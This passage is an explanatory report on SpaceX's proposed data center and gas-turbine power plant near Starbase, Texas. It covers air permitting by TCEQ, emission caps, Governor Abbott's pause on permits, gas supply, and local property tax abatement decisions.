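A city can adopt a moratorium on development under Chapter 212 of the Local Government Code, but only if it gives public notice, holds hearings and puts its reasons in writing. For commercial development, the city must either show a shortage of public facilities, such as water or sewer capacity, or explain why its existing rules cannot prevent harm to its infrastructure or to public health, safety and welfare. A commercial moratorium based on the second reason expires after 90 days unless the city extends it, and it cannot last more than 180 days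 in total. It also does not affect rights a developer has already gained by filing for a permit.

Because of these limits, the moratorium Brownsville was considering could only have given the city time to write permanent rules. Starbase has the same power to adopt a moratorium but no apparent reason to use it against its largest taxpayer.

The Texas Regulatory Consistency Act of 2023, which critics nicknamed the "Death Star" law, limits cities and counties more broadly. It bars them from regulating in fields that several state codes already occupy, including those on labor, property, natural resources and business, unless another statute expressly allows it. People and trade associations harmed by a local rule that violates the act can sue to overturn the rule.

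Ordinary zoning is fairly safe from legal challenge because a separate state statute expressly authorizes it. New kinds of rules, such as requirements for how a data center operates, are riskier for cities. The law's wording is broad, so a city may not know whether a rule is valid until a court decides. A small city might drop a rule to avoid the cost of defending it.

Houston sued over the law, and San Antonio and El Paso joined the case. A Travis County judge ruled it unconstitutional in August 2023. In July 2025 a state appeals court threw out that ruling because the cities had not shown standing to sue, which left the constitutional question open. The dispute has since reached the Texas Supreme Court. Opponents also want the Legislature to repeal the law. The next regular session opens in January 2027.

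Repeal would give cities like Brownsville more confidence to regulate data centers, but it would probably change little in Starbase. The moratorium statute and the 2023 law both protect developers from overregulation by cities. They give residents no way to challenge a city for regulating too little, which is the more likely complaint about a city run by SpaceX employees.

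## The power plant: air permit, gas supply and the grid

Starbase has no authority to issue air permits. TCEQ, the state's environmental agency, issues them and applies the same rules in Starbase, in Brownsville and outside any city. The agency approved SpaceX's gas turbines on November 16, 2026, just under ten weeks after the company applied. Three days earlier, SpaceX had applied for a second, much larger power source, 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells, and TCEQ has not yet decided on that application.

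### The turbines

Trinity Consultants, an environmental consulting firm, filed the turbine registration for SpaceX on September 8 and paid a $900 fee. The registration covers two phases. SpaceX would first run 35 turbines that it calls temporary, then replace them with eight larger, permanent ones. The models and ratings in the table come from The 956 Report, which took them from the filing.

| Phase | Turbine | Number | Output of each (MW) | Total (MW) |
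|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 6 | 6 | 25.4 | 152.4 |
| Temporary | GE Vernova TM2500, Gen 8 | 2 | 27.4 | 54.8 |
| Temporary | Mitsubishi FT8 | 9 | 27.1 | 243.9 |
| Temporary | Solar SMT-130 | 18 | 16.48 | 296.6 |
| **Temporary, all** | | **35** | | **747.7** |
| **Permanent** | GE Vernova 7E | **8** | 88.56 | **708.5** |

The reported total of 43 generators includes both the initial units and the permanent turbines that will replace them. Their combined output would be 1,456 megawatts, almost twice what SpaceX plans to run. The permanent turbines are to start "as the initial units are removed from the site," so some of each kind may run together during the changeover, but not all 43.

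SpaceX gave no date for the changeover and entered "TBD" for the start of both construction and operation. The wait for new gas turbines now extends into the early 2030s, according to Сизов (2026), in *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Unless SpaceX has already ordered the eight permanent machines, the temporary ones could be there for years.

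### How a standard permit works

SpaceX used a standard permit, a set of terms that TCEQ writes once for a whole class of equipment. This is quicker than the process for some other plants, in which TCEQ engineers study the individual proposal and write terms for it. To register for a standard permit, the applicant lists its equipment, calculates the emissions and shows that the plant meets the terms. TCEQ staff check the calculations against those terms but do not consider whether the site is a good place for a power plant.

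TCEQ has two standard permits for gas generators. It introduced the newer one on January 30, 2025, as an alternative to the existing permit. SpaceX registered under the "Air Quality Standard Permit for Electric Generating Units," which appears to be the older one.

The public can comment when TCEQ writes a standard permit. Under *30 Tex. Admin. Code § 116.603*, the agency must then answer the comments in writing and publish its response in the Texas Register, the state's official journal. But people who live near a plant that registers under the permit years later could hardly have known to comment at the time.

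The Texas Administrative Code requires public notice for some registrations, including those for certain concrete batch plants, which mix cement, sand and gravel. Neighbors of the 748-megawatt power plant do not receive such a notice.

A plant that needs the stricter federal permit goes through a much more public process. When NRG applied to build new gas units at its Cedar Bayou power station east of Houston, it had to put the draft permit and the agency's preliminary decision on public display, according to a letter sent with TCEQ's *Preliminary Determination Summary*. Anyone the emissions may affect can also request a contested case hearing, under Texas notice rules published by the EPA. The hearing resembles a trial, with both sides calling witnesses before an administrative judge, who then makes a recommendation to TCEQ's commissioners.

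Critics object that data center developers use the quick permitting route for plants far too large for it. Simon (2026), in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, reported that Texas regulators were letting AI data centers start thousands of pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review. Dozens of data centers in the state have obtained these minor permits, according to The Texas Tribune's version of the investigation.

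The comparison with dry cleaners is a little unfair, because a standard permit for generators has its own emission limits. The complaint about notice is harder to answer. TCEQ spokesperson Laura Lopez said in November that the agency would evaluate applications "under all applicable state and federal laws and regulations." It may do so, but the critics object that those laws allow a large power plant to be approved without notice to its neighbors.

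Federal requirements may soon loosen as well. In August, Rives reported in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed to stop requiring states to give notice and hold hearings before they issue minor permits, leaving the decision to each state. The change would weaken any argument that Texas's practice violates federal law.

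### Work before the permit

Thomas found in satellite images that SpaceX had started installing the turbines early, which raises a legal question. The Texas Administrative Code's *Rule §116.110 Applicability* (2022) requires a developer to either hold a permit or satisfy the conditions of a standard permit "before any actual work is begun on the facility."

It is unclear whether SpaceX broke the rule. The company had registered in September, but it may have needed TCEQ's approval before starting work. The images show installation, not turbines running. TCEQ issued the permit anyway, and news coverage mentions no penalty.

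### The cap on nitrogen oxides

Gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. SpaceX proposed limiting the temporary turbines to 248.86 tons of NOx a year, and TCEQ kept that figure in the permit, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX为Starmind数据中心申请燃料电池供电，排放许可面临合并审批争议* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on TechCrunch and Bloomberg. The limit is 1.14 tons below the federal major-source threshold of 250 tons.

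The threshold comes from a Clean Air Act program called Prevention of Significant Deterioration, which covers places where the air already meets federal standards. A plant above the threshold must use the best available pollution controls, which regulators determine case by case. Its owner must also model the plant's effect on the surrounding air and go through public notice and comment. Opponents can ask for a contested case hearing. The process can easily take a year.

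Federal rules count what a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year, unless an enforceable limit holds it to less. At full power all year, the 35 turbines would emit about 458 tons. SpaceX therefore needed the cap to stay under the threshold, and the cap restricts how much the turbines can run:

- 248.86 tons is about 54 percent of 458 tons.
- 54 percent of 748 megawatts is about 406 megawatts.

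If all the turbines pollute at the same rate, the plant can average only about 406 megawatts over a year, though it can produce more on any given day. SpaceX could raise the average somewhat by running its cleanest turbines most. Because a data center needs power day and night, the annual limit restricts how much computing the temporary turbines can support.

The permanent turbines may not face the same constraint. TechCrunch reported that eight of the original 35 temporary turbines would stay and emit 244 tons a year, but according to SpaceX's filing, eight larger turbines will replace all 35. The filing is more likely to be right, because even the eight most powerful temporary turbines could generate only about 217 megawatts. At the whole group's average emission rate, they would emit roughly 133 tons in a full year, well below the 244 tons reported.

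The 244-ton estimate probably covers the eight permanent turbines. If it assumes full power all year, the permanent plant could run continuously and still stay below 250 tons.

The narrow margin makes accurate monitoring important. At full power, the temporary turbines emit about 1.25 tons of NOx a day, so the 1.14-ton margin is less than one day's emissions. Operators of large turbines usually measure NOx continuously in the exhaust stacks, or test the stacks from time to time and calculate emissions from fuel use and running hours. It is unclear which method SpaceX will use. In either case, the company collects the data, keeps the records at the plant and shows them to inspectors on request, so it would know before the inspectors if the plant exceeded its cap.

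Even with the cap, the plant is still subject to a separate threshold of 100 tons that triggers a federal operating permit. This permit gathers a plant's existing limits and monitoring duties in one document. The permitting process includes public notice, but it generally adds no new emissions limits and usually comes too late to affect whether the company builds the plant.

### The fuel cell application

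On November 13 SpaceX asked TCEQ for an air permit for more than 13,000 fuel cells from Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, and they emit much less NOx than turbines. The permanent turbines alone would give the site 0.75 gigawatts. Adding the fuel cells would bring the total to about 5 gigawatts, half of Musk's company-wide target of 10 gigawatts for 2027.

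The fuel cells would support training of an AI model for Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of data center satellites, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026). The application doesn't show that they would supply all the site's power. Neither SpaceX nor Bloom Energy has confirmed an order, and 4.3 gigawatts is about two years of Bloom's current production, so SpaceX is unlikely to install all the cells soon.

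Their estimated emissions are 57 tons of NOx, 188 tons of volatile organic compounds and 245 tons of carbon monoxide a year. Each figure is below 250 tons, but adding the turbines changes the result:

- The fuel cells and the temporary turbines together could emit about 306 tons of NOx.
- With the eight permanent turbines instead, the total would be about 301 tons, if the 244-ton estimate is theirs.
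- Carbon monoxide would exceed 250 tons if the turbines emitted more than 5 tons of it.

A plant below the 250-ton threshold can usually add equipment without the stricter permit, as long as the addition is also below 250 tons. But a company may not split one project in two to avoid that permit. SpaceX argues that TCEQ should review the turbines and the fuel cells separately because they are economically independent.

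凤凰网 noted that federal rules also allow regulators to combine emissions from activities that have the same owner, belong to the same industrial category and are on adjacent land. SpaceX owns both projects, which share a site. Its turbine registration also lists computer processing as the site's main industry, which makes it hard to argue that the turbines belong to a different category from fuel cells that power computers.

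SpaceX's best argument may be that the projects would power different computers. TechCrunch reported that the turbines would power conventional AI chips and the fuel cells would power chips SpaceX is designing for its satellites. Two data centers that could each operate without the other might count as separate projects.

SpaceX's dealings with Starbase weaken that argument. The city's hearing notice describes a single development with one gas-fired power plant and one "super-compute facility." *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) also links the fuel cells to the $24 billion data center. If SpaceX asks the city for a tax break on one project, TCEQ would have good reason to ask why the same development should count as two projects under air pollution rules.

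Michael Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA office that sets air quality policy, has compared splitting large developments into small permits to building with Lego. He was describing the industry in general. TCEQ will decide whether SpaceX is splitting its project this way, and had not answered TechCrunch's questions by December 1.

### The governor's pause

In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's electricity regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, to audit all data centers trying to connect to the grid and to gather information on tax incentives, water use and effects on neighborhoods. He paused new grid connections for data centers during the audit. The order did not stop SpaceX's turbines because they didn't need a connection.

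On September 21, thirteen days after SpaceX registered the turbines, Abbott ordered TCEQ "to halt all permits sought by data centers" until ERCOT had completed its review. Four weeks later, the oil and gas watchdog group FracTracker and the advocacy group Public Citizen identified 35 steps that TCEQ had taken on data center projects since the order. Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that in 14 of these steps, TCEQ put an application on a faster track or gave it to an engineer. In another 11, TCEQ cleared projects under its stormwater rules, and in seven it certified a project's estimate of its emissions. The other three were public notices.

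Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, replied, "No permits have been approved," and indicated that the order covered approving permits, not processing applications. But TCEQ suspended some construction permits that its automated system had cleared, then shut the system down and required paper applications.

Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, on November 3. On Friday, November 13, his office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. The agency resumed permitting on Monday, November 16, without telling the public, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026). TCEQ approved SpaceX's turbines the same day.

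ERCOT had not published its findings, though by November 5 it had responses from 93 percent of 465 projects. It plans to deliver its full report on December 10, and the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity in Texas, is to discuss it on December 17, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of Foxhall's Texas Tribune article. Abbott had told TCEQ to wait for a completed review, then let it resume permitting almost four weeks before the report was due.

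Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen objected that TCEQ was issuing permits without sharing the review's results or explaining how it would use them. Her criticism is fair, because if the pause was meant to let regulators learn from the review, they should have waited for its findings.

TCEQ approved SpaceX's turbines on the first working day after it heard from Abbott's office, so its staff had probably done most of the review earlier, either before September 21 or during the pause. Steven Schar, the agency's interim executive director, wrote on October 19 that TCEQ had paused the applications the order covered. It is unclear whether he counted SpaceX's registration among them, since SpaceX never mentioned a data center in it.

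### Hinojosa's proposed moratorium

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She promised during her campaign to keep data center approvals paused until the Legislature passes new laws. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) described this as a pledge to reinstate the moratorium when she becomes governor.

A pause on approvals would not cancel the turbine permit. TCEQ could revoke it only on legal grounds, such as a serious violation, and SpaceX could contest the decision. The agency could also amend the standard permit after public notice and comment, then require existing plants to meet the new terms. This would take time and affect every other plant registered under the permit.

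Hinojosa may also find TCEQ less cooperative than Abbott did. The governor appoints its three commissioners to staggered six-year terms, so Abbott's appointees will still run the agency when she takes office. Abbott's pause depended on officials willing to follow his order. If the commissioners resist hers, she might need the Legislature to pass a moratorium.

The fuel cell application is much more vulnerable to a moratorium. TCEQ took 69 days to approve the turbines, and the same period starting November 13 would end on January 21, two days after Hinojosa takes office. The agency could move faster without another pause, but the dispute over combining the two projects could slow it down. A moratorium in January could leave SpaceX with permission for about 0.75 gigawatts but not the other 4.3.

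### Why the power plant is on the site

A large data center would normally buy its power from the grid. ERCOT used to consider connection requests one at a time, but now studies proposed data centers in groups. In spring 2027, it will tell the first group, called Batch Zero, how much power each project can have. Batch Zero will receive all the grid's spare capacity until 2032, according to Hiar and Webb.

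The deadline to qualify for Batch Zero was in July 2026, before SpaceX asked Brownsville to release the land. Projects outside Batch Zero will probably have to wait years longer for new power plants and transmission lines. Hiar and Webb concluded that SpaceX would likely need to generate its own power for years before it could connect to the grid.

On-site generation lets SpaceX avoid this wait and run the data center without power from the grid. But the plant has no outside source of power when a turbine fails, so SpaceX will need to keep some capacity in reserve. With one of the eight permanent turbines out of service, the other seven could produce about 620 megawatts.

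Speed probably matters more to SpaceX than efficiency. Musk has said that electricity, not chip supply, is the main limit on expanding AI computing. Mobile turbines can start producing power long before a conventional plant would be ready, which is also why xAI used them in Memphis.

### Gas supply

SpaceX is building Starpipe, an 8-mile gas pipeline to Starbase due to open in January 2027. The company or one of its subsidiaries will presumably own it. The Railroad Commission of Texas, an elected three-member body that oversees the oil and gas industry, regulates pipelines that stay within the state. State law bars cities from setting their own safety standards for these lines, so Starbase has little control over Starpipe.

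Starpipe's capacity can be compared with the fuel that the power plant would need. Turbines like SpaceX's turn about a third of the energy in gas into electricity, using roughly 10,500 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. A cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 Btu. At full power, the 35 temporary turbines would need:

- 748,000 kilowatts × 10,500 Btu × 24 hours = about 188 billion Btu a day
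- 188 billion Btu ÷ 1,037 Btu per cubic foot = about 180 million cubic feet a day.

Under the NOx cap, gas use would average closer to 100 million cubic feet a day over a year. The permanent turbines would also need about 180 million cubic feet a day at full power, because their total capacity is slightly smaller but they are probably less efficient.

SpaceX's rockets need far less gas than the power plant. A Starship and its booster carry very roughly 1,000 metric tons of methane, equal to about 52 million cubic feet of gas. At 25 launches a year, the number federal regulators approved for Starbase in 2025, the rockets would use less than 4 million cubic feet a day on average, not counting tests and losses. A pipeline sized only for that average would be far too small for the power plant.

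Sergio Chapa, a gas industry analyst, wrote earlier in 2026 that the line's capacity pointed to either much more launch activity or "additional on-site natural gas uses beyond rocket fuel production." The data center fits the second explanation, but Chapa did not know of the hearing notice when he wrote, and SpaceX may have chosen a large pipe mainly to refuel rockets quickly.

Starpipe, the 8-mile line into town, probably doesn't cross the data center site, because the site is about 13 miles west of the launch pad and the town is close to the pad. SpaceX could connect the plant to the same upstream supply or build a separate line. It advertised for a lawyer to work on gas pipelines, which suggests that it expected to need more than Starpipe.

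To generate 4.3 gigawatts, the fuel cells would need roughly 680 million cubic feet of gas a day, almost four times as much as the turbines. This assumes that the fuel cells turn about half of the gas's energy into electricity. SpaceX would probably need another pipeline for them even if Starpipe could serve the turbines.

### Whether an independent city could have stopped the plant

A city that opposed the turbines would have had few ways to fight the air permit. SpaceX's registration did not lead to a contested case hearing that the city could join. A local government can send recommendations to TCEQ, but the agency does not have to follow them.

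Texas courts have also limited what cities can do once the state has approved a plant. Houston tried to use a local permit ordinance to block a concrete-crushing plant that already had a TCEQ air permit for its site. In 2013 the Texas Supreme Court ruled against the city, because state law does not let a city's air pollution ordinance forbid what the agency has authorized.

Land-use rules would have been a better tool for limiting the project. If the site had stayed in Brownsville, SpaceX might have needed an exception from the proposed five-acre limit on data centers, whatever TCEQ decided about the turbines. Without a data center to power, SpaceX would have had much less use for the state permit.

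It is less certain that Brownsville would have used its leverage. Its commissioners voted unanimously to release the land in exchange for water money, and they might have accepted a power plant on similar terms. But they voted ten days before SpaceX filed the registration. If they had kept the land, they could have read the filing and bargained over the plant.

Local opponents have challenged SpaceX at TCEQ before. In July 2024 the company applied for a permit to discharge water from its launch pad, which it sprays heavily during launches. In its *contested case hearing request* (2025), the South Texas Environmental Justice Network accused the agency of rushing the review, which reached the stage TCEQ calls technically complete in less than two months. The state approved the permit despite such objections, according to San Antonio Current's *State regulators approve Elon Musk’s SpaceX to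 release wastewater*.

An objection from Brownsville might have carried more weight than one from an advocacy group, but the wastewater case gives little reason to think TCEQ would have refused to permit the turbines. Delay was a more realistic aim, because a new governor was due in January and even two months of bargaining over land use could have put the whole project at risk.

Starbase's status could matter more after the plant starts running. Texas lets local governments inspect for air pollution and sue over violations that affect their area, but a city can sue only if its governing body votes to do so. Jordan Buss, one of the three people who would vote in Starbase, is in charge of environmental, health and safety matters at SpaceX. Cameron County can also sue, so local enforcement does not depend on Starbase alone.

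## Tax relief: the county's refusal and the city's pending decision

SpaceX asked both Cameron County and Starbase to exempt the data center and power plant from property tax, though it could build without a tax break. The county has refused to take the request further, and the city has not yet decided.

### How a Chapter 312 abatement works

Texas has no general property tax exemption for data centers. A company has to negotiate tax relief with each local government that taxes its site, according to Compute Law Blog's *Texas property tax and local tax breaks for AI data centers*. The usual tool is an abatement under Chapter 312 of the Tax Code. The owner promises specific improvements to a property, and the city or county agrees to exempt some or all of the value those improvements add for up to ten years.

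A government must adopt guidelines before it can grant tax abatements. The City of Fort Worth's *General Tax Abatement Policy* (2025) allows the city to grant an abatement to an eligible project but does not require it to. The City of Grand Prairie's *Tax Abatement Policy Guidelines* (2026) cap abatements at 65 percent for ten years, even for the largest data center campuses, and require companies to submit payroll records and invoices every year. SpaceX asked Cameron County for a 100 percent abatement. It is unclear what limit, if any, Starbase has set.

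The land must also lie in a reinvestment zone, as Fort Bend County's *2025 Tax Abatement Guidelines and Criteria for Granting Tax Abatements* (2025) require. A city normally holds a hearing to create one. Red Oak, south of Dallas, gave notice of such a hearing in the Ellis County Press for a data center expected to cost about $2.19 billion. SpaceX can skip this step because its site is already in an enterprise zone, which Texas law treats as a reinvestment zone.

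The government must then give at least 30 days' notice of the meeting where it will consider the agreement. The notice must name the owner and the applicant, identify the zone, describe the improvements and estimate their cost. Denton County's notice (2026) follows this list item by item, and Grimes County's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) for SpaceX's chip plant has the same form. The law doesn't require the notice to give the percentage, length or value of the tax break. Starbase's notice, posted 33 days ahead, is probably lawful, but it is unhelpful because it leaves out all three.

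The signing date also affects how much property value can be exempted. An abatement can exempt only the increase in the value of buildings and land over their value in the year of the agreement, and Texas values property as of January 1. If SpaceX signs in December 2026, the starting value is that of a nearly empty tract, which Brownsville had valued at $3,968, whereas signing in January 2027 would add everything built by January 1 to the taxable starting value. Equipment that reaches the site before the abatement period begins is also ineligible, which could exclude some of the turbines SpaceX was installing in November. These rules may be why the city scheduled its hearing for December 9 and the county planned one for December 29.

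### What a Chapter 380 agreement adds

An abatement stops a tax from coming due. A Chapter 380 agreement can go further, and cities often use one to refund taxes a company has already paid. Counties have a similar power under Chapter 381.

Chapter 380 sets no ten-year limit on agreements. State law requires local governments to report them to a public database, the Texas Comptroller's *Local Development Agreement Search Results*, which uses December 31, 2078 as a placeholder for agreements without an end date.

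Companies often combine the two. In Caldwell County, Edged Energy has a Chapter 312 agreement and two development agreements for a $7.3 billion campus, according to Compute Law Blog's *Texas special district and bond financing for AI data centers*. Its abatement includes payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs), negotiated yearly sums that a company pays in place of some of its property tax.

Starbase's Chapter 380 agreement with SpaceX could simply set the terms of a PILOT. It could also extend the tax break past the tenth year or refund tax on SpaceX's other property in the city. Depending on its terms, the agreement could be worth less than the abatement or much more.

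### Who taxes the site

Several local governments tax the same property, each at its own rate. The local appraisal district sets one value that they all use.

| Taxing body | Property tax relief it can grant | SpaceX's request |
|---|---|---|
| City of Starbase | Chapter 312 abatement, Chapter 380 grant | Hearing on December 9 |
| Cameron County | Chapter 312 abatement, Chapter 381 grant | Commissioners voted 3-2 against going further |
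| School district | No Chapter 312 abatement; a state program can reduce part of its tax | None reported |
| Special districts, such as port and college districts | Chapter 312 abatement | None reported |

School taxes are usually the largest part of a Texas property tax bill. A district can reduce them through the Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI), which Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* lists among the tax breaks residents should watch for. The governor must also agree to each JETI deal, so any request SpaceX made after January 19 would need Gina Hinojosa's approval. Without a deal, SpaceX would owe school tax on the data center even if the city and county both fully exempted it.

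Another tax break requires no local vote. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on equipment, which would save SpaceX $625 million on $10 billion of computers if it qualifies. It is unclear whether the company has applied. The exemption will cost the state at least $1.3 billion this year, up from about $150 million in 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

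### The 2014 abatement

In 2014 Cameron County's commissioners court approved a tax abatement to persuade SpaceX to set up in the county. The abatement expired in 2025 after ten years.

When Governor Rick Perry announced the project in 2014, he expected it to bring the county 300 jobs and $85 million of investment. By 2024, SpaceX had invested more than $3 billion and had more than 3,400 employees and contractors at Starbase, according to county figures that Greenwood traced to SpaceX.

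This record is the best local argument for a second abatement, but it doesn't show that the first caused the growth. SpaceX originally planned a modest commercial launch site. It needed a remote stretch of coast in the far south of the country, and later chose Boca Chica to develop Starship, a much larger program. A county tax break was probably a small factor in that choice.

### The county's vote

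SpaceX applied to the county on October 15 and revised its proposal on November 9. It asked for a 100 percent abatement for ten years, during which it would make PILOTs to the county. In the application, SpaceX projected about 500 permanent jobs and 5,550 construction jobs, in addition to the $24 billion of investment and the first-year taxable value of $13.8 billion.

Six days before the vote, Mosbrucker-Garza reported that commissioners were expected to approve the public notice on November 17 and to hold a hearing and a final vote by December 29. Instead, they met in closed executive session for several hours and then voted 3-2 against issuing the notice (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026, *Cameron County commissioners block tax break request for SpaceX’s $24B data center*). Without the notice, the county could not hold the hearing.

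County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr. and Commissioner Joey Lopez voted to continue. Lopez told KRGV that he wanted to review the numbers so that commissioners had "all the facts and figures" before they decided. His position was reasonable, because commissioners would have examined the final financial terms at the next meeting.

The other three's reasons for voting no are less clear, since most of the discussion took place behind closed doors. Marigny noted that critics of such deals question why a large company should get a tax break when its project adds to the demand for roads, utilities and other public services. In June, opponents in Brownsville had made a similar case against an abatement for Saronic, a company valued at $9.25 billion that builds autonomous ships, saying the deal would shift the tax burden to residents. "Providing jobs is not enough," one of them, Victoria Oseguera, told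 The Texas Tribune (2026). Saronic was expected to create 10,000 jobs, twenty times as many permanent jobs as SpaceX's data center.

Opponents of the Saronic deal also said it would take money from public schools. That objection is weak against SpaceX's requests to the county and city, because a Chapter 312 abatement does not affect school taxes.

By refusing tax relief, Cameron County gave up a chance to negotiate terms for the project. It has no zoning power over the site, but it could have used an incentive agreement to ask for local hiring, a guaranteed number of jobs or limits on noise. Public Citizen, which opposes these tax breaks, told state legislators it had repeatedly heard from county leaders that they didn't want to give away their tax base, but that an incentive agreement was their only leverage over a data center.

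Commissioners declined to start the formal abatement process and never voted on a contract. SpaceX can still build, and it said after the vote that it remained interested in discussing taxes with local governments. It could apply again, but the commissioners court would have to publish a new notice and wait at least 30 days, which is too long for the county to approve an abatement in time for the new year.

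### SpaceX's case for fixed payments

On November 19 SpaceX published a defense of its proposal. *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* (Giella, 2026) reports that SpaceX said its PILOTs would have given the county "substantial, predictable new revenue." The company also warned that tax rates might fluctuate without them. Most of a data center's value is in computers, which lose value fast and are replaced every few years, so the revenue of a county that taxes them will rise and fall.

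The warning about rates has a basis in Texas law, which limits how much more a county can raise from existing property each year without an election. When that property loses value, the formula allows a higher rate. If the county came to depend on the data center's taxes, it could end up charging other property owners more as the computers aged and lost value.

A rough calculation shows how large the swings could be. Every 10 cents of tax per $100 of value would raise $13.8 million in the first year. The example below rests on these assumptions:

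- Computers make up $10 billion of the $13.8 billion. The other $3.8 billion is buildings, cooling and the power plant.
- The computers are worth 75 percent of their first-year value in year two, then 50, 30 and 20 percent, and 10 percent from year six onward.
- The rest of the property loses 4 percent of its first-year value each year.
- The county's rate is 40 cents per $100, roughly its level in recent years. The city's is 55 cents, the rate it charged before the increase it discussed in August.

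| Year | Taxable value | County tax | City tax | County tax if SpaceX replaces all the computers in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.8 billion | $55.2 million | $75.9 million | $55.2 million |
| 3 | $8.5 billion | $34.0 million | $46.7 million | $34.0 million |
| 5 | $5.2 billion | $20.8 million | $28.6 million | $20.8 million |
| 6 | $4.0 billion | $16.2 million | $22.2 million | $52.2 million |
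| 10 | $3.4 billion | $13.7 million | $18.9 million | $17.7 million |
| **All ten years** | | **$255 million** | **$350 million** | **$345 million** |

SpaceX is right that county revenue would swing widely. It would fall by more than 60 percent in four years, then more than double in a single year if the company bought new computers. If the county hired staff based on the first year's revenue, it would soon have trouble paying them.

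But in this example, the PILOTs would have to average about $25 million a year to bring in as much as the tax, or about $27 million if the county could earn 5 percent interest on money it received early. If SpaceX replaced its computers once, the payments would have to average more than $34 million.

The size of the PILOTs doesn't appear to be public, but SpaceX's deal with Grimes County offers a rough guide. SpaceX agreed to pay that county $10 million at the start and $20 million a year for 35 years on a $55 billion project, according to Quartz (2026). At the same ratio, a $24 billion project would bring in about $8.7 million a year, roughly a third of the break-even amount. SpaceX may have offered Cameron County better terms, and a county can reasonably accept somewhat less money in return for certainty.

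The county could also spread the revenue out without granting a tax exemption. Most of the tax would arrive in the first three years, so the county could put the excess in a reserve and spend about $25 million a year for a decade. This would require local politicians to be disciplined about spending.

The ten-year term is a bigger problem for SpaceX's argument. By year eleven, the first set of computers would be worth a tenth of their original value or less, and SpaceX might have scrapped them. Supporters of abatements often point out that the property becomes fully taxable when the exemption ends, but that argument works well only for property that lasts, such as a factory that will stand for forty years. The county might be able to tax replacement computers during the ten years, depending on the wording of the agreement.

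The least certain assumption behind these numbers is the first-year value, which is $10.2 billion below the planned investment. If the gap exists because SpaceX would still be installing equipment, the taxable value could rise in the second year, in which case the example understates the revenue.

### What the abatement is worth in Starbase

The first-year city tax of about $76 million would be fourteen times the city's proposed budget for 2026. A full abatement would save SpaceX $350 million over ten years in this example. At the rate of about 80 cents that the commission discussed in August, it would save $509 million.

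Starbase would probably never collect close to these amounts, with or without an abatement. A city of several hundred people has no obvious use for $76 million a year, and its commission could lower the tax rate. With the data center on the tax rolls, a rate of about 3 cents would have raised the $4.3 million the city expected from property tax in 2025. At that rate, SpaceX would have paid roughly $4 million a year on the project.

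The abatement could therefore save SpaceX anywhere from $4 million to $76 million or more in the first year, depending on the tax rate that the commission sets. A friendly commission can keep SpaceX's taxes low every year without a contract. A contract would protect SpaceX if voters later elected a less friendly commission, since the city could not cancel the exemption merely because its members had changed.

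The decision matters more to the city's other property owners than these totals show. At 55 cents per $100 of value, the owner of a $200,000 house pays $1,100 a year in city tax. If the data center paid full city tax and the city cut the rate to 3 cents, the bill would be about $60. With a full abatement, the city would have to keep raising its money from the other property in town. SpaceX owns most of that too, so it would pay much of the tax either way, but the abatement would remove the main reason to expect a lower rate for other owners.

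Relying on SpaceX for tax revenue would also be risky for the city, because the data center would make up about 95 percent of the enlarged tax base. If Starbase built its budget around that revenue, a fall in the value of SpaceX's computers could cost the city more than all its other taxpayers contribute. The argument for fixed payments is therefore stronger in Starbase than in the county, which has many other sources of revenue. A modest payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) that covered the cost of fire protection, roads and inspections for the site would suit a small city.

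### What the commission will decide on December 9

The hearing starts at 7 p.m. The commission can approve, reject, change or postpone either agreement. An abatement needs votes from a majority of the commission's members, or two of the three. State conflict-of-interest law will determine whether the two members who work for SpaceX may vote.

In late November, Giella reported that the city commission would consider a 100 percent abatement for ten years, the same terms SpaceX requested from the county. SpaceX may well have asked the city for those terms too, but this is not certain because Giella doesn't give a source for them and city officials declined to comment.

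Besides the percentage of taxes abated, the agreements should settle whether SpaceX makes payments in lieu of taxes, whether replacement computers are exempt, and whether the tax break extends to later phases. The last point could matter most, because SpaceX has already applied for an air permit for the fuel cells. Chapter 312 requires the contract to let the city recover lost taxes if the owner fails to make the promised improvements, but it doesn't require a promise about jobs.

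The tax break will probably not affect whether SpaceX builds. The company arranged to buy the land, pledged up to $220 million for Brownsville's water supply and began installing turbines before either government had voted on taxes. After the county refused, it did not announce plans to cancel or move the project.

In late 2025 Starbase's commission also nominated two SpaceX projects for the Texas Enterprise Zone Program, which refunds state taxes to companies that create jobs in poor areas. The Texas Tribune (2026) raised the same doubt about this help, asking whether the company was seeking a reward for investments it had already planned. The state would pay the refunds, so the nomination cost Starbase almost nothing.

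The city's economic development corporation may also issue up to $3 billion in tax-exempt bonds to reimburse SpaceX for spaceport facilities, according to Mosbrucker-Garza (2026), in *Starbase EDC may issue $3 billion in tax-exempt bonds to support SpaceX*. In return, SpaceX would create 1,000 full-time jobs with average pay of $85,000. The bonds would not fund the data center. Investors accept lower interest on such bonds because they owe no federal income tax on that interest. A rate one percentage point lower would save SpaceX $30 million a year on the full $3 billion, mostly at the expense of the US Treasury. With the abatement, Starbase would instead give up its own revenue.

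### Data center tax breaks across Texas

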